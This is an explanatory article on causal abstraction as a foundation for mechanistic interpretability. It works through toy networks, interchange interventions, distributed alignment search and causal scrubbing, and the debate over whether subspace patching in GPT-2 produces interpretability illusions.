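# Causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and its critics

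## What does it mean to say that a neural network implements an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description of a complicated system gets the system's causes and effects right. AI researchers use it to decide whether a short, readable algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a neural network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) proposed the theory as the common foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Critics' two main objections are that the field's experiments can point to a mechanism the network does not use, and that the theory becomes empty if it sets no limit on how a network and an algorithm may correspond.

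Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes on the results, which are called activations. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation for any input, so in one sense none of the causes of the network's behaviour are hidden. But a person can't tell from the weights, of which a large language model has billions, what principles lie behind that behaviour.

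It is often easy to write down a sensible algorithm that produces the same outputs as a neural network, but this does not show that the network works the same way. Similarly, a correctly sorted list does not show which sorting method a computer used. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories of this kind, and their theory is meant to specify exactly what an algorithm must get right to be more than a just-so story.

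The hierarchical equality task makes the problem concrete. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and no otherwise. Two triangles followed by two squares should get a yes, as should a triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon. Two triangles followed by a triangle and a square should get a no. Psychologists use versions of the task to study abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it and pigeons have not, according to the review in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

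### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. With objects coded as 0 or 1, the equality algorithm has seven variables:

- A1, A2, A3 and A4 hold the four objects.
- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

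The last three rules are all XNOR, a logical function that returns 1 when its two inputs agree. A neural network is also a causal model, in which each neuron is a variable whose rule is the weighted sum and simple function described above.

An intervention overrides one of the algorithm's rules. For example, setting B1 to 0 means replacing the comparison of A1 and A2 with the constant 0 and running the rest of the algorithm as before. On the input (0,0,1,1), the algorithm normally computes B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1, but with B1 set to 0 it computes C = 0.

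Interventions can distinguish systems that behave identically in ordinary tests. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task with two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair match, as B1 does. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. This circuit is right on all sixteen inputs, and inspecting D1 would reveal the expected information. But setting D1 to 0 does not affect the output, because no other variable depends on D1.

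### The consistency condition

To compare a network N with an algorithm A, the theory uses two maps. The first, τ, takes a state of the network (a value for every neuron) to a state of the algorithm. The second, ω, takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two models are consistent if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

τ(state of N after i) = state of A after ω(i)

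Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the condition as a requirement that two procedures give the same result. The first is to intervene on the low-level model, run it, and translate the outcome into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention into high-level terms and then run the high-level model under it.

The condition goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, who called a high-level model that meets it an exact transformation of the low-level one. They intended it for science in general. For example, a physicist can reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, provided that both descriptions predict the same effects from heating it. Total cholesterol is their example of a high-level variable that fails. One type of cholesterol (LDL)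 is bad for the heart and another (HDL) is good for it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease, which means a high-level model cannot assign a single effect to raising total cholesterol.

Beckers and Halpern thought exact transformation too permissive. They showed that two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if few enough interventions are permitted and the probabilities are chosen conveniently. They therefore gave a series of stricter definitions, the strictest of which is constructive abstraction. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possible leftover group that the high-level model ignores. Each group has a rule for turning its values into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Together these rules fix both τ and ω, so states can't be paired up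 in one way and interventions in another. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

For a neural network, the groups are sets of neurons. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) chose this definition in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* partly because it lets the high-level model have far fewer connections than the low-level one. A sparse algorithm can be a correct abstraction of the whole network even if every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next.

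### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a hand-built network of thirteen neurons: four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four (here h1 to h4 and k1 to k4) and one output (y). It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
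- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0, and if they differ, one is 1 and the other is 0. Their sum is therefore 0 for a matched first pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and h3 + h4 works the same way for the second pair. The output y is 0 when the two sums agree and 0.01 when they differ, so y = 0 counts as the answer 1 and any positive y as the answer 0. The minus signs in the last line are needed because with +0.99 in both places, the input (1,0,1,0) would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.

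The proposed correspondence pairs each x with its A. It pairs h1 and h2 with B1, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise, and it pairs h3 and h4 with B2 in the same way. It pairs the output y with C and puts k1 to k4 in the leftover group.

The standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. The experimenter then does the same to the corresponding part of the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

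For example, the base input could be (0,0,1,1) and the source input (1,0,1,1). On the base, all four h activations are 0 and the network's answer is 1. On the source, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Running the base again with h1 and h2 fixed at their source values gives k1 = 1, k2 = 0, k3 = 1 and k4 = 0, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer changes to 0. In the algorithm, B1 is 0 on the source. Using that value in the base run, where B2 is 1, also changes C from 1 to 0.

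Patching the same source into a different base, (0,0,1,0), shows that the patch does not carry over the source's whole answer instead of just the result for the first pair. The base and source both have the answer 0, but the patched run gives 1 in both the network and the algorithm.

| Run | h1 to h4 | y | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
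| Base (0,0,1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| The same base, patched | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base (0,0,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The same base, patched | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Checking four cases is enough, even though sixteen inputs allow 256 combinations of base and source for B1 alone. The output depends on the first hidden layer only through the two sums, and each sum can only be 0 or 1. The network matches the algorithm in all four cases, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network.

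The rule for B1 can fail when an experimenter sets activations that no input produces. If h1 and h2 are both set to 1, which no 0/1 input does, they are equal, so the rule gives B1 = 1, a match. If the second pair also match, the algorithm's answer is 1, but y is 0.02 and the network's answer is 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the rules to be undefined for activations that no input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a value for every state. Under the newer definition, the claim that a network implements an algorithm covers the activations that arise on some set of inputs and swaps among them, but not other states that an experimenter might force on the network.

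### From an exact match to a score

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and this was already an issue in the first applications to language models. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was based on BERT, an early language model from Google. They used interventions, among other methods, to look for an algorithm that handles word meaning and negation, and concluded that the model implemented it at least in part.

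In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tied such experiments to the formal theory. Their test sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". Their candidate algorithm used the relations between matching phrases to work out the relation between whole sentences. A BERT-based model got 88.5% of the hardest test set right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. For each phrase in the algorithm and each candidate location in the network, the researchers took 1,000 examples, swapped activations between every ordered pair, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. These sets covered a significant number of examples for almost every phrase in BERT, but were much smaller in the LSTM.

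The same study compared interchange interventions with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but interventions revealed only a few locations where that information affected the answer. The other locations, like D1 in the circuit above, held information that the network did not use in the way the algorithm required.

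Later work usually reports a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The hand-built network scores 100%.

An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing which interventions were tested. Suppose someone pairs D1, which has no effect on anything, with B1 and draws bases and sources at random from the sixteen inputs. In half the draws, base and source have the same value of B1, so the algorithm correctly predicts that the circuit's output will not change, and D1's IIA is 50%. If the test includes only swaps that should change the output, the IIA drops to 0%. The 2021 study calculated its success rates on swaps of this kind. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's outputs.

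IIA is also a weaker test than constructive abstraction because it compares only the final outputs, on the inputs the experimenter chose to test, while constructive abstraction requires every variable of the algorithm to match after an intervention. A network could score 100% on one set of inputs and work differently on others.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of many ways to measure approximate abstraction. Any such measure requires choosing how to compare two states, which interventions to include and how to combine the results. IIA counts each output as right or wrong and takes the average, whereas the earlier *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest mismatch. The difference could matter in practice because an IIA of 99% is compatible with complete failure on a rare kind of input, which a worst-case measure would detect. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice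 to the user and suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs and not for others. A high average also doesn't show how much freedom the researcher had in choosing the correspondence, and the theory's critics object most strongly to this freedom.

The hand-built network is unusual because each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. When researchers trained a network on the hierarchical equality task, they found no grouping of its neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found the algorithm only after using a method called distributed alignment search to rotate a hidden layer's activations into new coordinates.

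## How did Geiger et al. bring patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis under one theory?

In the first version of their paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (January 2023), Geiger, Potts and Icard paired each variable of an algorithm with a separate group of neurons, so the theory did not cover a rotated hidden layer. They treated five existing methods as special cases of the theory, including causal mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations. A larger team revised the paper until December 2024, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in May 2025. In that version, Geiger and colleagues removed the restriction to separate neurons and covered many more methods, including path patching, causal scrubbing, distributed alignment search (DAS), sparse autoencoders (which break activations into many rarely active features) and activation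 steering (which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations).

### Concepts that share neurons

A single neuron in a trained network often helps to represent several concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this is a problem with a network that has only two hidden neurons. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. The obvious algorithm copies x1 into a variable V1 and x2 into a variable V2, then checks that both are 1. The network's hidden activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

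- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
- o = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive o means yes

The network is right on all four inputs, but h1 does not play the role of V1. With base input (0,1) and source input (1,1), taking V1 from the source changes the algorithm's answer to yes, but taking h1 from the source leaves the network's answer at no. Pairing h1 with V2 fails similarly, because each hidden neuron mixes both inputs.

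The match appears if the experimenter first undoes the rotation. The new coordinates are y1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2 and y2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2, which equal x1 and x2. Taking y1 from the source and rotating back gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

| Run | y1, y2 | h1, h2 | o | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0,1) | 0, 1 | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | no | no |
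| Source (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| Base with h1 from the source | 0.88, 0.68 | 0.60, 0.94 | −0.26 | no | yes |
| Base with y1 from the source | 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | yes | yes |

### Interventions that keep part of the old rule

After y1 is swapped, the new values of h1 and h2 still depend on y2, which the network still computes from the base input, so the swap does more than replace the rules for h1 and h2 with constants. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a broader operation, the interventional, which takes the old rules for some variables and returns new ones. In the example, the new rule computes h1 and h2 as before, rotates them, overwrites y1 and rotates back.

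Almost any change to a network counts as an interventional, including turning it into a completely different network with the same neurons. Geiger et al. use two conditions to pick out a narrower class that behaves like setting separate variables. If two operations target different things, their order must not matter. If they target the same thing, the later one must erase the earlier one's effect. A family of operations that meets both conditions is called an intervention algebra.

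Overwriting the digits of a number meets the conditions. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 2 gives 392 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 5 has the same result as setting it only to 5. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because flipping twice restores the original value. Geiger and colleagues prove that any family meeting the conditions is equivalent to ordinary interventions on some set of variables, which are the digits in the first example. These need not be the variables the model started with.

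For a neural network, the new variables come from an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the activations without losing information. Geiger and colleagues call this function a bijective translation and prove that the re-described network always satisfies the consistency condition with respect to the original. Constructive abstraction then works as before, but it groups the new coordinates instead of the neurons.

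Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any invertible map, not only rotations. A rotation should always be enough if the linear representation hypothesis is true and networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations, but they consider this assumption too restrictive to build into the theory. They cite "onion" representations in small recurrent networks as a case that may need a non-linear map, and argue that experiments should decide which re-description is useful. Critics who make the charge of emptiness are objecting to the use of any invertible map.

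### How distributed alignment search finds a rotation

In the two-neuron example the right rotation was known from the weights. DAS looks for one in a trained network by gradient descent, which means making many small adjustments that each reduce an error. It goes through the following steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the activations of one layer, h_base and h_source.
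2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy a chosen number of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

The patched activations are:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

Here m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to be copied and a 0 for each other coordinate, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The error, or loss, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's answer, summed over many pairs of inputs. It is large when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability. The network's weights stay fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own coordinates and can have its own source input.

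On the hierarchical equality task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to perfect accuracy and found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They also reached 100% IIA with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. The algorithm for this task had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

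The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, the researchers could split the subspace into one part for each word's identity, so the model was storing the two words separately and not the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation. In the equality network, they could not split the subspaces for "the first pair match" and "the second pair match" into representations of the individual objects. An IIA of 100% therefore does not show that a network has already computed a variable where the swap works, since the network may only store the information needed to compute it there.

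DAS also requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to copy. Trying every number for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 separate searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) avoided this with Boundless DAS, which learns m along with R. The entries of m can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 at first, move toward 0 or 1 during training, and are rounded for the final test.

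Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was far larger than the networks in earlier studies of this kind. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched for each one in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

| Algorithm | What the experimenter swaps | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
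|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

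Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 85%, which mostly limits how high the IIA can go. The boundary algorithms beat a random rotation by about 0.35, while the two alternatives beat it by only about 0.12, which is good evidence for boundary checks. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since removing the upper-limit variable from the longer one produces the shorter one.

The rotation matrix had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers reported the best of three training runs. The boundary algorithms scored well only at certain combinations of layer and position in the text. Because a search with this much freedom might be expected to succeed anywhere, that pattern makes a chance match less likely, although DAS can also find subspaces that mislead in other ways.

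### Patching and ablation as very small algorithms

Many older methods need no new coordinates. Researchers sometimes use "activation patching" to include replacing activations with zeros or averages, but Geiger and colleagues reserve "interchange intervention" for replacing them with values from a run on another input. When a researcher has a detailed algorithm in mind, patching is the test of constructive abstraction described earlier. Often the researcher has no such algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues supply one with just three variables.

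Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular part of a network. The total effect is the change in output when the input changes from x to x′. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays at x but the part is set to the value it would have under x′. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes to x′ but the part keeps the value it had under x.

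The hand-built equality network shows that the indirect effect can differ from the total effect. Its output y is 0 on both (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,0), so changing the first input to the second has a total effect of 0. But patching only h1 and h2, which carry the result for the first pair, raises y to 0.01. This is the indirect effect, so h1 and h2 are not a complete mediator. The direct effect is also 0.01, because the second pair changes from a match to a mismatch. Patching all four neurons of the first hidden layer makes the indirect effect equal the total effect for every pair of inputs, so the whole layer is a complete mediator.

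In the theory, a complete mediator corresponds to a chain, input → part → output, with no arrow that bypasses the part. The chain shows where information flows but not what the part computes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) makes a similar complaint that most studies use ad hoc tests and do not share a theory, but it proposes mediation analysis rather than causal abstraction as the common grounding for interpretability research. The choice between the two frameworks matters most when a researcher wants to test a claim about what a part computes, because this requires a more detailed algorithm than the chain.

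Path patching isolates a single route through a network. In the hand-built network, h1 affects the output through both k1 and k3. To isolate the route through k1, an experimenter can run the base input (0,0,1,1) with h1 set to its value from (1,0,1,1), which makes k1 equal 1. Running the base again with only k1 set to 1 gives y = 1. Patching h1 along both routes gives y = 0.01, because the route through k3 cancels almost all of the effect. Geiger and colleagues call the two-run procedure a recursive interchange intervention, since the value patched into the second run comes from a run that was itself patched.

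Ablation means disabling part of a network, for example by setting its activations to zero, to their average or to their values on a random input. Geiger et al. represent it as an algorithm with three variables that form a collider, meaning that the input and a switch both affect the output. The network behaves normally when the switch is 0, and when it is 1 the output is whatever the researcher predicts after the ablation. If the aim is to erase the concept "dog", the researcher might predict that the network will caption pictures of dogs badly and all other pictures as before.

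Circuit analysis uses the same collider with the opposite prediction. A circuit is a set of connections that supposedly suffices for some behaviour, so ablating all the other connections should leave that behaviour intact. For example, one team studied how the language model GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". They tested their circuit by replacing the activations outside it with their averages.

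Redescribing these experiments shows how little some of them test, though it changes none of their measurements. Geiger and colleagues point out that the collider has no variable for the concept itself. An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept without showing how.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an attempt by an AI safety organisation to replace case-by-case judgements of interpretability results with a systematic test. The researcher writes down an algorithm and says which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables. The test then replaces activations in every way that the hypothesis implies should be harmless:

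- A part that corresponds to a variable can take its activation from any input that gives the variable the same value.
- A part with no role in the hypothesis can take its activation from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and picks new inputs as it goes, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis being tested is right, the network should perform as well as before.

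Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They set 100% as the network's original performance and 0% as its performance with randomly shuffled labels. Their hypothesis involved three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified how two of the heads got their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

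They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35%, and a version that let information travel by more routes recovered 86%.

A team member later commented that they did not know whether such numbers meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, eventually said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field. Another commenter replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

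Causal scrubbing uses the researcher's algorithm only to select replacement inputs. It never matches an intervention on the algorithm with one on the network, so it does not test whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues model scrubbing with the same three-variable collider as circuit analysis, where turning on the switch should preserve the output. In this case the translation does change what a good result shows. The replacements preserve the network's output, but the network may not follow the proposed algorithm.

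### Where the tests disagree

For example, in the hand-built network with the base (0,0,1,1), scrubbing could take the values of h1 and h2 from (1,1,0,1), because the first two values are equal to each other in both inputs, but not from (1,0,1,1), where they differ. An interchange intervention can use (1,0,1,1) as the source and check that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives an extreme example of a hypothesis that only scrubbing accepts. Under this hypothesis, every part of the network matters and stores all the information it receives. No two different inputs then count as equivalent, so scrubbing has nothing to replace. Performance therefore cannot fall, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing.

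Scrubbing can also be too lenient because it compares average performance before and after the replacements. If the replacements make the network worse on some inputs and better on others, the effects can cancel out. IIA scores each swap separately, so a success on one input cannot hide a failure on another. Redwood Research acknowledge that a hypothesis can also score well while leaving out part of how the network works. Some components suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply, and these components only do harm on inputs where it does. A hypothesis that omits them can therefore score well on those inputs.

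In other cases scrubbing is the stricter test. Suppose A feeds into B and C, B feeds into C and D, and C feeds into D. There are three routes from A to D, but patching B and C can combine at most two inputs at D. Scrubbing treats each route as if it had its own copy of the network's parts, so it can combine three, and it may reject a hypothesis that passes every interchange intervention. Jenner and colleagues doubt that the strictest test is always best, partly because it can force an explanation to include more of the network. It is also unclear how much a failure on combined inputs should count against a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour, since a single input might never put the network in that state.

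## Can patching a subspace suggest a mechanism the model does not use?

Patching a subspace can also put a network in a state that no single input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can make a network behave as if the experimenter had changed a variable, even though the network does not normally use that subspace to carry the variable. They call this an interpretability illusion. In January 2024, several developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) replied that it is not an illusion.

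### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Patching along a direction can only have the intended effect if the two inputs' activations differ along it and if changes along it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from different places:

- A disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the network responds to it.
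- A dormant direction could affect the output, but it hardly varies across normal inputs.

A direction halfway between these two has both properties. The inputs differ along it because of its disconnected part, and patching that difference also moves the activations along the dormant part.

Their toy network has one input x, three hidden activations and one output y:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- y = 2 h2 + h3

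The network copies its input to its output through h3. h1 is disconnected, meaning it does not affect the output, and h2 is dormant, meaning it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the experimenter patches along the direction (1,1,0). The source exceeds the base by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the patch splits the 4 evenly, adding 2 to each.

| Run | h1, h2, h3 | y |
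|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with h3 from the source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base patched along (1,1,0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both patches give an output of 5, so we can't tell from the output which one changed the activation that normally carries x. Patching h1 alone or h2 alone would have left the output at 1.

### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes a sentence like the one about Mary, John and the milk by giving the name that is not repeated. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. They write this signal to the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the model adds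 its output. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it.

Layer 8 also has an MLP, a block that turns the residual stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 activations. It then multiplies these by a matrix, W_out, to turn them back into 768 numbers. The MLP sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little to the task. So a subspace there that seemed to carry the signal would be suspicious.

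W_out turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions in which changes have no effect on the MLP's output. The directions at right angles to the nullspace form the rowspace. Any direction is the sum of a nullspace part, which is disconnected from the output, and a rowspace part. The nullspace test patches along the rowspace part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch relied on the disconnected part to tell the inputs apart.

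The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch would make the model predict the repeated name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training set.

Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

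FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the right name to its probability for the wrong one. It averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. An FLDD of 0% means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, 100% means it made the two names equally likely, and a negative value means it increased the right name's advantage. The paper also reports IIA, which here is the share of patches after which the model predicted the repeated name.

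| What the experimenter patches | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction lost about 70% of its effect without its nullspace part, and the residual-stream direction lost about 10%. The comparison is not exact. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so the researchers counted a direction there as disconnected if three of the name mover heads did not respond to it.

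Other results suggest that the MLP does not normally carry the signal. Its output barely depended on the order of the names in normal runs but depended on it strongly after the patch. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS still found a direction, and patching it had an even larger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training had put the signal there. Patching 100 dimensions instead of one did not solve the problem. The FLDD was 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers separated the nullspace and rowspace parts.

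Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating parts of a model. The MLP receives the signal from the residual stream even if it doesn't use that signal, and W_out can write to any direction in the residual stream. But they demonstrated the effect in only two settings.

The second setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching along the direction often worked, but patching the whole MLP, or only the rowspace part of the direction, had almost no effect.

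Each of these patches has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched word as a rank-one edit, which adds to W_out a matrix built from two vectors. The ROME method already edited facts this way, and other researchers had been puzzled that it worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Dormant directions could explain this. The edit changes what the model recalls, but its success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

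### Does the nullspace test reject true directions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the nullspace test would also reject h3, the activation that carries x in the toy network. Since y = 2 h2 + h3, the rowspace is the line through (0,2,1), and the component of h3 along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this component changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label h3 illusory.

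Their arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the length of the vector. A patch uses the vector twice, first to measure the difference between the inputs and then to add that difference, so the effect grows with the square of the vector's length. The rowspace part of h3 has a squared length of 0.2, so the output rises by 0.8 instead of 4. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling the rowspace part to that length gives an output of 5.

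| Direction | Output after the full patch | Rowspace part, not rescaled | Rowspace part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1,1,0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors, which they say would make the problem worse for h3. In this network, rescaling removes the problem. But the rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here, because the supposedly illusory direction passes it too. The rowspace is a single line, so any direction with a nonzero component in the rowspace gives the same vector after rescaling. The toy network therefore provides little evidence about whether the test works in GPT-2, where the rowspace has 768 dimensions and different directions can get different results.

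Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of this calculation, that activations usually vary in the nullspace as well as outside it, which is compatible with a faithful representation. A large nullspace component is therefore weak evidence of an illusion by itself. The case against the MLP direction is stronger because patching the whole layer did not work, while patching a direction worked even with random weights.

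### Did the experiments find anything to explain?

Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of the prompts right. They add that FLDD can exaggerate small changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% although nothing important has changed.

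Unlike in that example, the odds in the IOI prompts typically start at 33 to 1. An FLDD of 46.7% would reduce them to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even though the model still predicts the right name. Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for a single component because several heads write the position signal, and changing one of them may not change the answer.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment and found an IIA of 0% for every individual head in layer 8, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the signal. Those two heads together reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across heads. If so, a low IIA cannot show that a component plays no part, which supports the paper they were replying to.

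However, a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. The IOI experiment shows that DAS can find a misleading direction with a moderate effect, but it does not show that such a direction can reach the high IIA that advocates of causal abstraction normally require.

The success rates for factual recall were much higher, but there DAS trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that this only matches the network to a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that the direction would probably not work for other facts. This is a serious weakness in the evidence about DAS, but it matters less for the link to fact editing, since an edit to one fact need not generalise to others.

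### Dormant or cancelling?

The two sides agree on much of what happens in GPT-2. The rerun gave an IIA of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, close to the original results, and also traced the position signal mainly to the attention heads in layer 8. Wu and colleagues accept that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they object to calling them illusions and see these directions as facts about the network's geometry.

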